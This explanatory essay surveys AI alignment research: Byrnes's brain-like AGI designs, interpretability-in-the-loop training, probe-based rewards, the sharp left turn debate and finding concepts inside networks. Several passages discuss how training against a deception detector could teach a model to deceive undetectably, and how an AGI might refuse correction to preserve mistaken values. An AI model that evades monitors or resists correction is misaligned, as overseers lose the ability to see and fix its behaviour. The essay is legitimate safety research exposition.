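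The aliens in the story have no faces and communicate by gurgling, so no innate circuit for recognising people would respond to them. Byrnes attributes his concern for them to a detector that the brain trains during life. The brainstem has crude innate circuits for human faces, voices and touch. When these circuits register a person, the brain updates the detector, a learned model that recognises people from patterns in the world model. When they don't, the learning rate drops to zero, but the detector still responds to thoughts about people. A man can therefore feel the suffering of a friend in another country.

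To see why the brain would need this arrangement, suppose a man's value function gives the thought of his distant friend in pain a valence of −10, simply because it resembles seeing a friend in pain. In this toy example, the valence moves a tenth of the way towards the reward he actually receives each time he has the thought. If the innate circuits respond only to people he can see or hear, the distant friend produces a reward of 0. After 20 such thoughts the valence is

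−10 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ −1.2,

and he hardly minds any more. If the learned detector recognises the friend's suffering and triggers a reward of −10 each time, the valence stays at −10.

The detector would also stop responding to thoughts about the friend if it kept learning while he was away, because it would learn that those thoughts occur when nobody is in the room. Setting its learning rate to zero prevents this. An AGI's designers could do something similar by updating an assessor only while the AGI watches labelled videos, and leaving it active but unchanged the rest of the time.

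Byrnes says that his description is simplified. Taken literally, it would train the detector only when people are present, so the detector would have no examples of their absence and could end up responding to everything. A working design would need reliable labels for both cases.

Pausing updates can also preserve mistakes. Byrnes thinks a detector can trigger the reaction it predicts, and he uses this to explain why some people stay afraid of harmless spiders. The thought of a spider causes alarm, and nothing in the brain signals that the alarm was unnecessary. The fear can last through thousands of encounters, though carefully designed exposure therapy can reduce it. An assessor that had learned the wrong idea of harm could keep it in the same way.

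We know from everyday life that people care about others they can't see, but the mechanism is speculative. Byrnes's fullest account is a preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), which he presents as a hypothesis about what the solution might generally look like. Its abstract sketches a mechanism that combines visual heuristics in the superior colliculus, supervised learning in the amygdala, and brainstem signals that adjust learning rates. Evidence that each of these exists would not show that together they produce compassion. One reader of his work found such a scheme plausible for spatial tasks, such as moving an object, but doubted that the brain has anything like it for caring about other people's mental states.

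Other readers questioned how much compassion explains. One estimated that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing Omega's button, and argued that most of us behave well largely because we depend on each other and might get caught. Another pointed out that almost nobody objected to slavery for most of history, even when slaves were suffering in front of them. Byrnes largely accepts these points. He doesn't claim that everyone is kind, and he thinks we should expect a reinforcement learner to be indifferent. He is interested in compassion because its existence suggests that some reward functions can produce it. As with shame, this doesn't tell designers how to reproduce it, let alone how to do so reliably in a system much more powerful than a person.

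### Would the reward ruin its own detector?

Many AI safety researchers strongly oppose training a system on the output of an interpretability tool. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, has named this practice "The Most Forbidden Technique". If developers penalise every thought that a detector flags as deceptive, the system may become less deceptive, or it may learn to deceive in ways the detector misses. Developers may then lose their ability to see what the system is doing when they need it most.

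Byrnes agrees about language models, but his *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) argues that a brain-like design avoids the most obvious form of the problem. In a language model, the same weights determine both what the model does and how its internal activity represents that behaviour, so training the model to lower its deception score can change either. In a brain-like AGI, the detector reads the world model, which learns from prediction errors and not directly from reward. Reward therefore doesn't directly train the AGI to represent deception in a form the detector can't recognise.

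He qualified this in a correction added on 13 February 2026. He considers an AGI whose world model already contains two deceptive plans, only one of which sets off the detector. If the AGI happens to try the other, it avoids the penalty and becomes more likely to do so again. It could also move gradually towards such a plan if partial versions earned some reward. Because of the separation, reward still can't directly create the undetected plan, but a capable AGI might well think of it anyway.

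The value function can also influence the world model indirectly, by steering the AGI's attention. Byrnes suggests, for example, that some autistic adults learned in early childhood to direct their attention in ways that avoid the innate reaction to another person's anger, because they find that reaction overwhelming. On his theory, they still understand that the person is angry, but the understanding no longer triggers the reaction.

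Byrnes has varied somewhat in how robust he considers human compassion. In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a 2026 discussion thread, he called it "generally pretty robust" because it doesn't disappear as people age. When a reader of his later post suggested that the brain's technique must simply be very robust, he replied that he didn't think it was, even with beliefs and desires kept separate, and that he thought it would be hopeless without that separation.

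Readers wondered whether developers could build the same separation into a language model. One suggested gradient routing, which confines a training update to chosen parts of a network. Rewards from a detector would then change only the parts responsible for desires. The reader admitted that a language model may have no such parts, and that creating them might make the model less capable.

### Rewarding a language model for correcting itself

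The most detailed experiment is in *Features as Rewards*, by Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire. They tried to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. They used Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers.

The detectors were probes, small models that read a property from a larger network's internal activity. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than Gemma, provided the labels by checking Gemma's claims through web searches. One probe learned to find factual claims in Gemma's answers, and another learned to estimate whether each was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma could keep it, retract it or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores served as reward.

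The researchers multiplied the probe's score by two others, one for readability and one for relevance. Multiplication works well when every score lies between 0 and 1, because any score near 0 brings the product close to 0. A response that scored 0.9 for accuracy, 0.9 for readability and 0.1 for relevance would get a reward of about 0.08.

After training, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model when the probes helped choose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The trained model by itself produced only 10% fewer. Inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it added another 35 percentage points, apparently by making the model more careful in the rest of the answer. The corrections added the final 13 points by resolving errors. Even the original model produced roughly 30% fewer hallucinations when it used the probes and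 inserted its corrections, so much of the gain didn't depend on using the probes as a reward.

The trained model's answers contained an average of 63.4 factual claims, compared with 63.6 before training, so it hadn't simply become vague. Its results on standard tests barely changed. But the probes caught only 56% of its hallucinations, and the model failed to deal properly with 42% of those. Gemini provided the training labels and graded the final results, so the probes may have learned some of its mistakes without the evaluation revealing them. The researchers did check samples by hand.

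Prasad and colleagues also estimate that the probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, while Gemini would have cost about $344,000. The probes judged corrections better than Gemma did when it was asked to score them in words. When each method chose the best of 256 attempts, the probes' choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often. For this task, Gemma's internal activity contained useful information that was missing from its verdicts, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a reward from a learned concept.

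However, the experiment rewarded the model for its text, not its thoughts. During training, the reward probes read the internal representations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new model's text. The new model could raise its reward only by writing different text, so this was a behaviourist reward in Byrnes's sense, though it took little compute and drew on what the original Gemma had learned. The researchers did this to keep the new model from learning to evade the probes. They found that it worked over 360 training steps, but say that further training might change this. The experiment also didn't involve a world model that kept learning or an agent that made long-term plans.

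Goodfire emphasises that the probes still worked as monitors after training. They gave almost the same results when reading the trained model directly, which suggests that training had changed the relevant internal activity very little. In July 2026 the company described a reproduction of the method on its own training platform, which set off another argument about the forbidden technique. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* (2026) answers that the real danger is training on every reliable monitoring method until none is left. Byrnes's monitoring assessors, whose scores never enter the reward, would be one way to keep some methods in reserve. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, by a researcher who has worked on such methods, makes a more cautious case. It leaves open whether using them in the most advanced models would do more good than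 harm, and argues for doing the research needed to find out.

### When a good indicator makes a bad reward

Instead of probes, some researchers use features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It learns the features without labels, and people then try to work out what each represents. The features can guide training without serving as the reward. *SAEPO* (2026) uses them to decide which parts of a response deserve credit, and *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) uses them to choose and order training problems in mathematics.

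*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) describes a small experiment that used features of Octo-Base, a model that controls simulated robots, as a reward. Some of these features were associated with success in a small pilot, so they looked like a promising source of frequent feedback for a robot that otherwise finds out only at the end whether it has succeeded. The experiment sampled several short action sequences from the model and picked the one with the highest feature score, without training the model further.

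Selecting actions by feature score produced much higher scores than choosing at random, but no more successes. Over four test episodes, the unmodified model succeeded four times, the researchers' own sampling procedure three times, and selection by feature score once, the same as random choice. Four episodes are too few to estimate how often this would happen. But the features had accompanied success when the robot acted normally, and in this test that association did not hold when actions were selected for high feature scores.

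## The case that a value tied to a learned concept cannot be trusted

Suppose designers find an AGI's concept of human flourishing, attach a high value to it, and see the system behave well. The AGI then keeps learning for years, inventing technologies and facing choices that its designers never anticipated. Sceptics doubt that it would still pursue what its designers meant, mainly because of a difference between beliefs and values.

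If the AGI developed a vaccine and wrongly believed that it worked, it would revise that belief when vaccinated people fell ill, contrary to its predictions. But if it had come to count people as flourishing when they are permanently sedated and content, it could sedate a thousand people and correctly predict that they would be content and that their relatives would be horrified. It would then have no prediction error to learn from.

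### Why competence might improve while values don't

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this argument in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). Byrnes quotes it at length in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), his review of the debate that followed. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. A system with false beliefs makes predictions that fail and plans that don't work, so it can discover its mistakes without help.
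2. A system that extends a value in a way its designers would hate gets no such signal, because all its predictions may be right.
3. There are a great many self-consistent ways to extend a value to new situations, and the designers would accept few of them.
4. A system that keeps learning by itself will therefore become more competent, while nothing keeps its values close to what the designers meant.

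If nearly all ways of extending a value were acceptable, a lack of correction would do little harm. Even if few are, the system's values might not get worse, but ordinary learning wouldn't correct them if they did.

Direct value setting creates this asymmetry in the AGI, because the world model keeps learning while the designers freeze or restrict the value function.

The concept of flourishing is part of the AGI's world model, so prediction errors can improve it, but only by teaching the AGI how people live and what they call flourishing. An AGI that expected lonely people to be happy, for example, would soon find out otherwise. But if nobody has ever had to decide whether a copied mind running at a thousand times normal speed can flourish, the AGI has no human judgment to predict.

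An AGI tends to protect its values, including mistaken ones, and people do the same. Byrnes had argued that someone who loves the moon wouldn't tape a paper circle to her ceiling and make herself believe it was the moon. A reader of his *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023) replied that people do this sort of thing all the time. For example, some bodybuilders inject synthol, which makes them look more muscular than they are, and people who say they value harmony avoid the arguments that would settle a dispute.

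Suppose someone already counts the paper circle as the moon. If she accepts the correction, she has to protect a distant rock, which is much harder than protecting a piece of paper. That is worse by her current values, so she refuses the correction. Another participant objected that bodybuilders have all kinds of motives, so it isn't clear that the ones using synthol have missed their own target. But an AGI's designers do have a target in mind, and the AGI could refuse their correction because accepting it would be worse by its current values.

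### Aiming an AGI at diamonds

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, expects an AI's abilities to generalise abruptly while its values do not, an event he named the "sharp left turn" in 2022. He guesses that some team's AI will start to generalise so far beyond its training that it masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. Nobody will have trained it for its greatest feats, just as nobody bred humans for rocket engineering before the moon landing. Soares expects that its good behaviour, which had looked reliable, will not carry over to its new circumstances.

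In a survey of other researchers' plans later that year, Soares explains the difficulty using the deliberately simple goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice, so it is far easier to define than truth, let alone human flourishing. Developers could train an AGI to make diamond-like things in many environments, but Soares expects that it would do something else after the sharp left turn. He writes that we have "basically no idea" how to direct such a system towards a concept we choose.

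The survey is certainly pessimistic, though it gives no figure like the 90% chance of failure that Byrnes once attributed to Soares. Soares is sceptical of all three conditions that he thinks must hold for interpretability tools to solve the problem: the tools must still work on difficult concepts after the turn, the AGI must have an architecture that makes it easy to aim, and the tools must give people a deep enough understanding to do the aiming.

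A brain-like AGI might well have a suitable architecture, because its designers would know where its value function was. But in *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”* (2023), Soares expects the first powerful minds to be tangles of parts with no clearly separate goal, whose behaviour depends on how they resolve their internal conflicts. He considers most of the alignment problem to be pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, and much less of it to be deciding what to point it at.

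Soares also answers an objection from an imagined version of Vivek Hebbar, another alignment researcher. If designers could measure perfectly how good each outcome was, the objection goes, every training update would teach the AI a little about how to get things done and a little about what was worth doing. With enough training, the AI should become both capable and good.

Soares replies that an AGI would gain many of its abilities outside training. People today can do far more than their distant ancestors mainly because of culture and textbooks, not genetic change. Similarly, an AGI could use each discovery to make the next without learning anything more about what its designers value. This reply applies especially to direct value setting, where the designers intervene once and the AGI gets no further instruction about values as it makes new discoveries.

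*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that, for at least some parts of the design, people will have to rely on a theory of cognition that works on the first real attempt with high stakes. Designers could test their edit on a weaker system, but that system wouldn't yet have made the discoveries that are supposed to cause the trouble.

### The comparison with evolution

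Yudkowsky and Soares both support their case with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire rather than a desire for genetic fitness, which none of them could have understood. Humans can now understand genetic fitness, but they haven't adopted it as a goal, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing.

Byrnes thinks evolution is too unlike AGI training to teach us much about the details, so he replaces it with a fictional demigod called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to be good at passing on their genes. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of rewards, such as pain for injuries and pleasure for sweet food. She tests them in Africa, where they behave much as she hoped, and then leaves them alone.

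When Ev returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal contraception. People take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Few seem to want to maximise their genetic fitness. If they did, they would bid their life savings for the chance to donate sperm. Their brains are basically the same as when she left, but they have transformed their circumstances by learning, and her rewards have led them to things she never considered.

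Two other writers on AI, Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, think Ev should be fairly pleased, because humanity hasn't died out, most people still want children, and their descendants may one day settle the universe. Byrnes answers that we can't say whether Ev would be pleased, since she is fictional and we can give her whatever aims we like. He cares more that she would be surprised, because the designers of an AGI might be surprised too, and unpleasantly.

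Ev's experience is only weak evidence against direct value setting, because she never tried it. The people in her test environment had no concept of genetic fitness for her to attach a value to. One reader of Byrnes's review thought this difference was grounds for hope, because concepts are useful for applying across situations that look and sound different. A value attached to a concept should therefore carry over better than one based on sensory signals like sweetness.

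Byrnes accepts that designers could do better than Ev by giving an AGI an explicit desire for the thing they want. But he knows of no historical precedent for fixing a learned concept as a permanent goal, so he finds it hard to predict how such an AGI would turn out.

### Why values might carry further than abilities

AI researchers Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope argue that an AI's values are likely to generalise better than its abilities. In Byrnes's sympathetic summary, their main reason is that people usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes, for example, has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against anyone making one. If people can give an AI their preferences at all, they can give it preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do. When the AI is unsure, it can ask them or act cautiously.

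Another reader added that AI developers can specify what they want in far more detail than Ev did. She used a few crude drives, while language models learn from millions of personal stories, judges' decisions and thousands of philosophy books. This reader also expected AI to improve gradually, so developers could notice what one generation lacked and add it to the next.

Byrnes doesn't think the good behaviour of current models can settle the matter, because he believes the sharp left turn hasn't happened yet. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* uses the term for the point at which AIs begin open-ended learning on their own, coming up with new ideas, judging which ones make sense, and continuing to build on the good ones. Human mathematicians can do this. A group of them locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data and no software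 to check their proofs. In early 2025 Byrnes judged that publicly available models couldn't learn this way to any significant degree.

Byrnes thinks both sides can be right, depending on how much the AI does alone. While people take part in each round of discovery, they can say how their preferences apply to whatever has just come up, and Millidge and Pope's argument works well. If the AI runs through many rounds by itself, each one may change its options and its ways of thinking, and its motivation to be helpful has to survive all of them. Byrnes expects people to build such AIs eventually, since an AI can't run a company unless it can keep working out things nobody anticipated. He guesses that the change will be more gradual than a single training run, but he fears that people will waste the extra time.

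An autonomous AI could perhaps apply its inventiveness only to the problem people had given it, such as designing a protein, and never rethink its own desires. Byrnes considers this neither safe by default nor doomed to fail. Much would depend on how the AI had learned to be inventive.

He also sees a limit to what supervision can achieve. He thinks governments fund research on dangerous viruses even though the risks far outweigh the benefits. An AI that followed their preferences would help with that research. To try to talk them out of it, the AI would need good judgement from some other source, and the ability to learn human preferences wouldn't show that it had such judgement.

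Some researchers would rather not depend so heavily on an AI's values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sketched an alternative in essays that preceded *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, his critique of one of the central arguments of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In it, people would control AIs' options as well as their motivations, well enough to use their labour. With limited options, an AI that misunderstood a value could do less damage. Byrnes's flourishing plan doesn't have that protection, because it gives the AGI no particular desire to accept correction. He says the plan has to keep working over unlimited rounds of discovery without anyone changing its course.

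### How Byrnes became more pessimistic

By early 2025 Byrnes had gone from undecided about his plan to leaning pessimistic. He would say little more in favour of such plans than that they were "not completely certain to cause human extinction". That August, he warned in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that the plan would build an AGI's motivations on "shifting sand", because a concept like flourishing is a loose bundle of associations that change as the AGI learns.

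Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because of an illusion. "Human flourishing" is largely a synonym for "good", so when someone asks you whether a strange future would involve human flourishing, you imagine it from several angles, notice how you feel, and say yes if it seems good. Your own moral reactions let you apply the concept to new cases, though the concept seems to extend well by itself. An AGI without those reactions would have only its learned associations, and Byrnes expects it to make mistakes that we would find surprisingly blatant.

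Language models can already give sensible answers about whether a science-fiction scenario counts as flourishing. Byrnes gives this little weight, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so the scenario isn't really new to the model. He has in mind a future as unfamiliar to us as today's world would be to an ancient Egyptian.

One reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* thought it gave innate instincts too much credit. Anthropic's Claude models can reason about fairly unfamiliar moral questions using intuitions they picked up from human writing and later training. People also get much of their morality from culture. Hardly anyone had utilitarian intuitions before the 18th century, but some people now feel them strongly because they thought about the ideas until their feelings changed.

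This is a good reason to doubt that an AGI would need human instincts to reason well about ethics, but it offers less support for a plan that protects one value from change. The reader's account depends on new moral ideas passing from the world model into the value function, and the patch that keeps the value of flourishing from fading would also restrict that learning.

It is also unclear how badly things would go if the value extended wrongly. Some researchers expect scheming and human extinction, while others expect an AGI that makes philosophical mistakes or produces a good future that could have been much better. Byrnes leans towards the first view, but concedes that this is "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument underneath it".

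In his December 2025 annual review, *My AGI safety research* (2025), he compared his plan with an alternative he had been considering since at least 2022, in which designers leave the AGI's desires alone and give it a reward function inspired by human social instincts. He thought both approaches had severe problems that might not be solvable. Setting desires directly seemed to clash with continuous learning and with changes in the world and in the AGI's concepts. He was also still unnerved by how alien the resulting motivations would be.

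His biggest worry about social instincts was that they might have good effects only in an agent that thinks at human speed and lives in a human society, where nobody has overwhelming power. He had realised during the year that the two approaches were points on a spectrum, but this hadn't helped much, since he thought "the whole spectrum stinks". By the time he wrote *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he was much more pessimistic about setting desires directly and was focusing on the reward function.

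### Rewards modelled on human social drives

Byrnes turns to social drives mainly because some people do turn out wise and kind. If people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs presumably can too. If people can't, he thinks we are doomed whatever we do. Human drives are also familiar, which makes it easier to think of ways that copying them might fail. And when an old concept doesn't fit a new situation, an AGI with human-like drives could do what people do, which is think about the situation and see how they feel.

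He would start with two drives. *Sympathy Reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that she is suffering. *Approval Reward* makes it pleasant to think of having the approval of people one admires. He believes the desire for approval can grow over time into pride in being honest or helpful, even when nobody is watching.

He would leave spite out, or keep it very weak. Even so, a powerful AGI with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, so it might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Approval Reward should counteract this by making the AGI care about people's own wishes and about what sort of agent it is. But an AGI that mainly wanted admiration could brainwash people into adoring it. The two drives would have to be balanced, and nobody knows how.

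The AGI might also care about the wrong things. It could be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or care so much about teddy bears that it spent resources on them that people needed. Its power could also undermine its honesty. Byrnes notices that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. A superintelligence could be certain that nobody would catch it. Byrnes concludes that honesty can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if it comes from the right kind of pride.

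That conclusion shapes the version Byrnes currently likes best, which he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would find confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful, and would come to take pride in working out the truth and telling people about it. It would then study how to protect the world from dangerous AIs and discuss the options with people, who would decide what to do. Byrnes says of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but every alternative he can think of seems worse to him.

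In the same notes, he corrects his earlier account of compassion. He had partly explained people's concern for distant strangers by saying that the brain pauses certain kinds of learning when nobody else is present. He now thinks that this pausing by itself produces things like phobias, and that kindness requires the reward to respond to the right thing, such as the belief that someone is happy. He has also found no way to avoid the trade-off between updating an AGI's values too much and updating them too little, though he now leans towards continuing to update them, as people do.

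A reward based on social drives still requires finding concepts inside the network, in this case the concepts of human emotions. Byrnes leans towards letting the AGI form them by watching a great deal of human behaviour, and then having programmers find and label them.

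## Can the intended concept be found inside the network?

Programmers who want to attach value to human flourishing, or reward to human emotions, have to find the unlabelled patterns that represent these concepts in a network that nobody designed. Byrnes is fairly optimistic about this step, at least for flourishing, but he worries more about what a powerful AGI would do with the concept afterwards.

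Work on language models partly supports him. For many concepts, researchers can build a good detector from about a hundred examples and simple arithmetic. It is harder to show that the detector responds to the intended concept, and harder still when the concept involves the system's own motives.

### Evoking a concept

The usual method is to compare the network's activity when the system is thinking of the concept with its activity when it isn't. Designers show the system examples that involve the concept and others that don't, and record its activity each time. Each recording is a list of numbers, one for each unit in the network, which earlier sections called *z*.

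The simplest detector comes from subtracting one average from another:

*w* = (average *z* with the concept) − (average *z* without it).

To score a new thought, the designers multiply each unit's activity by the matching entry in *w* and add up the results, which gives

*d*(*z*) = *w* · *z*.

A linear probe computes the same kind of score, but a training algorithm chooses *w*. The probe turns its score into a probability that the concept is present,

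*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *z* + *b*)),

where *b* shifts the threshold. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce the average penalty, which is −log *p* for an example with the concept and −log(1 − *p*) for an example without it. Confident mistakes cost the most, so the probe settles on whatever combination of units best separates the two sets.

The two methods can give different answers. Suppose a toy network has two units. Flourishing adds 2 to the activity of the first unit, while a loud soundtrack adds 3 to both, whatever the video is about.

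| Video | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing, quiet | 2 | 0 |
| Flourishing, loud | 5 | 3 |
| No flourishing, quiet | 0 | 0 |
| No flourishing, loud | 3 | 3 |

The average is (3.5, 1.5) for the videos with flourishing and (1.5, 1.5) for the others, so subtraction gives *w* = (2, 0). This correctly describes what flourishing does to the network, but it makes a poor detector because the loud video without flourishing scores 6 and the quiet video with it scores 4. A probe would learn to subtract the second unit from the first, which cancels the noise. With *w* = (1, −1), both videos with flourishing score 2 and the other two score 0.

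However, the probe's direction is less useful for activating the concept artificially. Designers who followed it would raise the first unit's activity and lower the second's, although the second unit has nothing to do with flourishing.

In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, which are directions that a linear classifier finds for a concept people have chosen. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published a related method for language models as part of what they called representation engineering. It pairs examples at random and finds the direction along which the pairs differ most.

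### What detectors find in language models

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained it. The researchers measured how often a detector gave a higher score to a random example with the concept than to a random example without it. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

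Subtracting averages scored 0.942, linear probes 0.940, and the 2023 method 0.712. Features from sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels, scored 0.695 when the researchers picked the feature using existing descriptions of what each one meant, and 0.917 when they picked it using the labelled examples.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect a more abstract concept, whether a user means to do harm. They trained a linear probe on about 4,000 prompts to a Gemma 2 model and tested it on about 3,900 from other sources. Some test prompts used jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with a harmful request) that had not appeared in training. The probe scored 0.999 even on these unfamiliar prompts.

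Detectors using a handful of sparse autoencoder features did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but carried over less well to new ones. The team had expected them to do better, because a detector using a few meaningful features seemed less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. Partly because of this result, the team cut back its basic research on autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders sometimes outperformed other methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of other methods did not consistently improve results.

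One difficulty is that an autoencoder's level of detail depends on its size. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes how a feature for "math" tends to split into "algebra", "geometry" and so on as the autoencoder gets larger. Someone searching the features for human flourishing might find separate ones for health, friendship and satisfying work, but none for flourishing as a whole.

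So designers who can supply good examples should probably start with averages or probes. Autoencoders may be more useful for noticing things nobody thought to look for, including mistakes in the examples.

### The thing, the words and the video

Byrnes points out that the neurons active when someone in a video says "human flourishing" might represent a person saying the words, or a person saying the words in a YouTube video, rather than flourishing itself. If all of these occur together in every example, arithmetic cannot separate them.

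Suppose that in another toy network, one unit tracks how well people are doing and a second responds to the phrase "human flourishing." A video of an expert talking about human flourishing over pictures of a thriving village produces the activity (5, 4), and a video about parking produces (1, 0). The difference is (4, 4), so the detector responds as much to the phrase as to how well people are doing. An AGI that valued this pattern could do about as well by getting people to repeat the phrase as by helping them.

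The designers can fix this by adding a silent film of the village, at (5, 0), to the positive examples and a recording of someone reading the phrase from a list, at (1, 4), to the negative ones. The averages are now (5, 2) and (1, 2), and their difference is (4, 0). The phrase no longer affects the difference because it appears equally often in both sets.

A fuller set of contrasts would also separate the phrase from the act of saying it on video:

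| Example | People do well | The phrase appears | Someone says it on video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent film of a thriving village | yes | no | no |
| Letter describing a happy life in other words | yes | no | no |
| Dictionary entry for the phrase | no | yes | no |
| Actor reading the phrase from a list | no | yes | yes |
| Expert using the phrase over pictures of the village | yes | yes | yes |
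| Actor reading a parking notice | no | no | no |

The designers should also include flourishing gardens, which share a word with the concept, and famines, which share its topic but are the opposite of what the designers want.

Smith and colleagues ran into this confusion in practice. Their harmless prompts included questions, but their harmful ones were all instructions, so one of the best features for telling the two sets apart was one that responded to question marks. The team noticed because it was using an autoencoder whose features people could inspect, and it then cleaned the data. Kantamneni and colleagues could find such accidental patterns with simpler tools too, but with either method a person has to recognise that the pattern is accidental.

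A detector can score well by responding to vocabulary rather than the intended concept. Wu and colleagues deliberately included difficult negative examples in which a related word had a different meaning, but a classifier that only counted the words in the text, without looking at the network, still scored 0.914, close to the best result. The harmful-intent study had a better test, because some harmless prompts contained a harmful request but asked the model only to put it in capitals or find synonyms. The probe still did almost perfectly. It had seen similar prompts in training, but it must have been using more than the presence of harmful words.

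A system that understands language doesn't entirely separate a thing from its mention. Someone who reads the word "cake" thinks of cake, so a good detector of the cake concept should respond to the word at least a little. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes this effect in Anthropic's Claude models. The paper uses a technique called the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction for each entry in a model's vocabulary. On average across a thousand texts, activity along the direction for "orange" makes the model more likely to say "orange", immediately or later.

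Researchers asked a model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the sentence, "orange" was the strongest reading at several layers, though nothing in the model's output revealed this. In broader tests, concepts the prompt didn't mention almost never appeared in this way. Telling the model to ignore a concept sometimes made it appear, and just mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as asking the model to focus on it.

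This lets designers evoke a concept just by asking. It also means that even a perfectly accurate detector of *thinking about* flourishing would respond to a plan to have everybody chant the phrase. To reject that plan, the system has to distinguish a thought in which people flourish from one that only brings flourishing to mind. Byrnes's simple model of valence, which averages over the parts of a thought, doesn't obviously make this distinction.

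### Stimulating and suppressing the candidate

Contrasting examples show when a pattern is active, but not whether the network uses it. Designers can test this by intervening. To stimulate a candidate with direction *w*, they add *αw* to the activity *z*, where *α* sets the strength. To suppress it, they remove the part of *z* that lies along *w*.

If researchers have found the AGI's concept of human flourishing, stimulating it while the AGI plans a new town should make the AGI think of clinics and parks. Suppressing it should make the AGI worse at judging how the residents' lives will go, without affecting its knowledge of drains. If stimulation only makes the AGI say "human flourishing" more often, the researchers have probably found its representation of the phrase rather than the concept.

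Wu and colleagues ran this kind of test with their 500 concepts. They stimulated each concept in a model while it followed an unrelated instruction. Another model gave the response three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The combined score was low if any of the three was low. Stimulation scored 0.239 when the concept was found by subtracting averages, 0.165 with sparse autoencoders and 0.098 with linear probes. Simply asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894.

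The probes detected the concepts as well as the averages did, but were less than half as good at producing them. This may be because a probe uses some units only to cancel out distractions, as in the toy example with the loud soundtrack. Wu and colleagues didn't test that explanation, but they found that stronger stimulation made models worse at following instructions.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got much better results from autoencoders by changing how they chose the features. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where users tag their posts with topics like baseball, and looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag. They also tuned the strength of stimulation for each feature separately. The features then worked about as well as a standard light form of retraining, but less well than asking the model.

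Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised to find that features they had chosen only for matching the tags also controlled what the model wrote. This is encouraging for designers, who would have to start from the same kind of match. But getting a model to bring up baseball is a modest test, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe stimulation as "controlled damage" to the model.

The Claude experiments tested whether models reason with the concepts that researchers locate. In one prompt, the researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word "spider", but the researchers found it at intermediate layers using the Jacobian lens. When they swapped the activity for "spider" with that for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar unstated middle step, swapping concepts produced the answer that fit the new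 concept in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

A value function needs a concept that works in every plan involving it. The closest test swapped one concept for another, such as China for France, and used the same swap for questions about the capital, the language and the continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, the swap changed the answer as expected in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. It failed most often when the original concept was only weakly active. Swaps between number words worked poorly, perhaps because the model handles small numbers differently, or because its concept of a number doesn't match the word for it.

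Designers should be careful about what they attach a value to, because a concept inside a network can affect one task and not another. In one experiment, researchers gave a model passages in Spanish and replaced its activity for "Spanish" with its activity for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The concept was present during both tasks, so a causal test has to use the kind of task that matters, which for an AGI would be planning.

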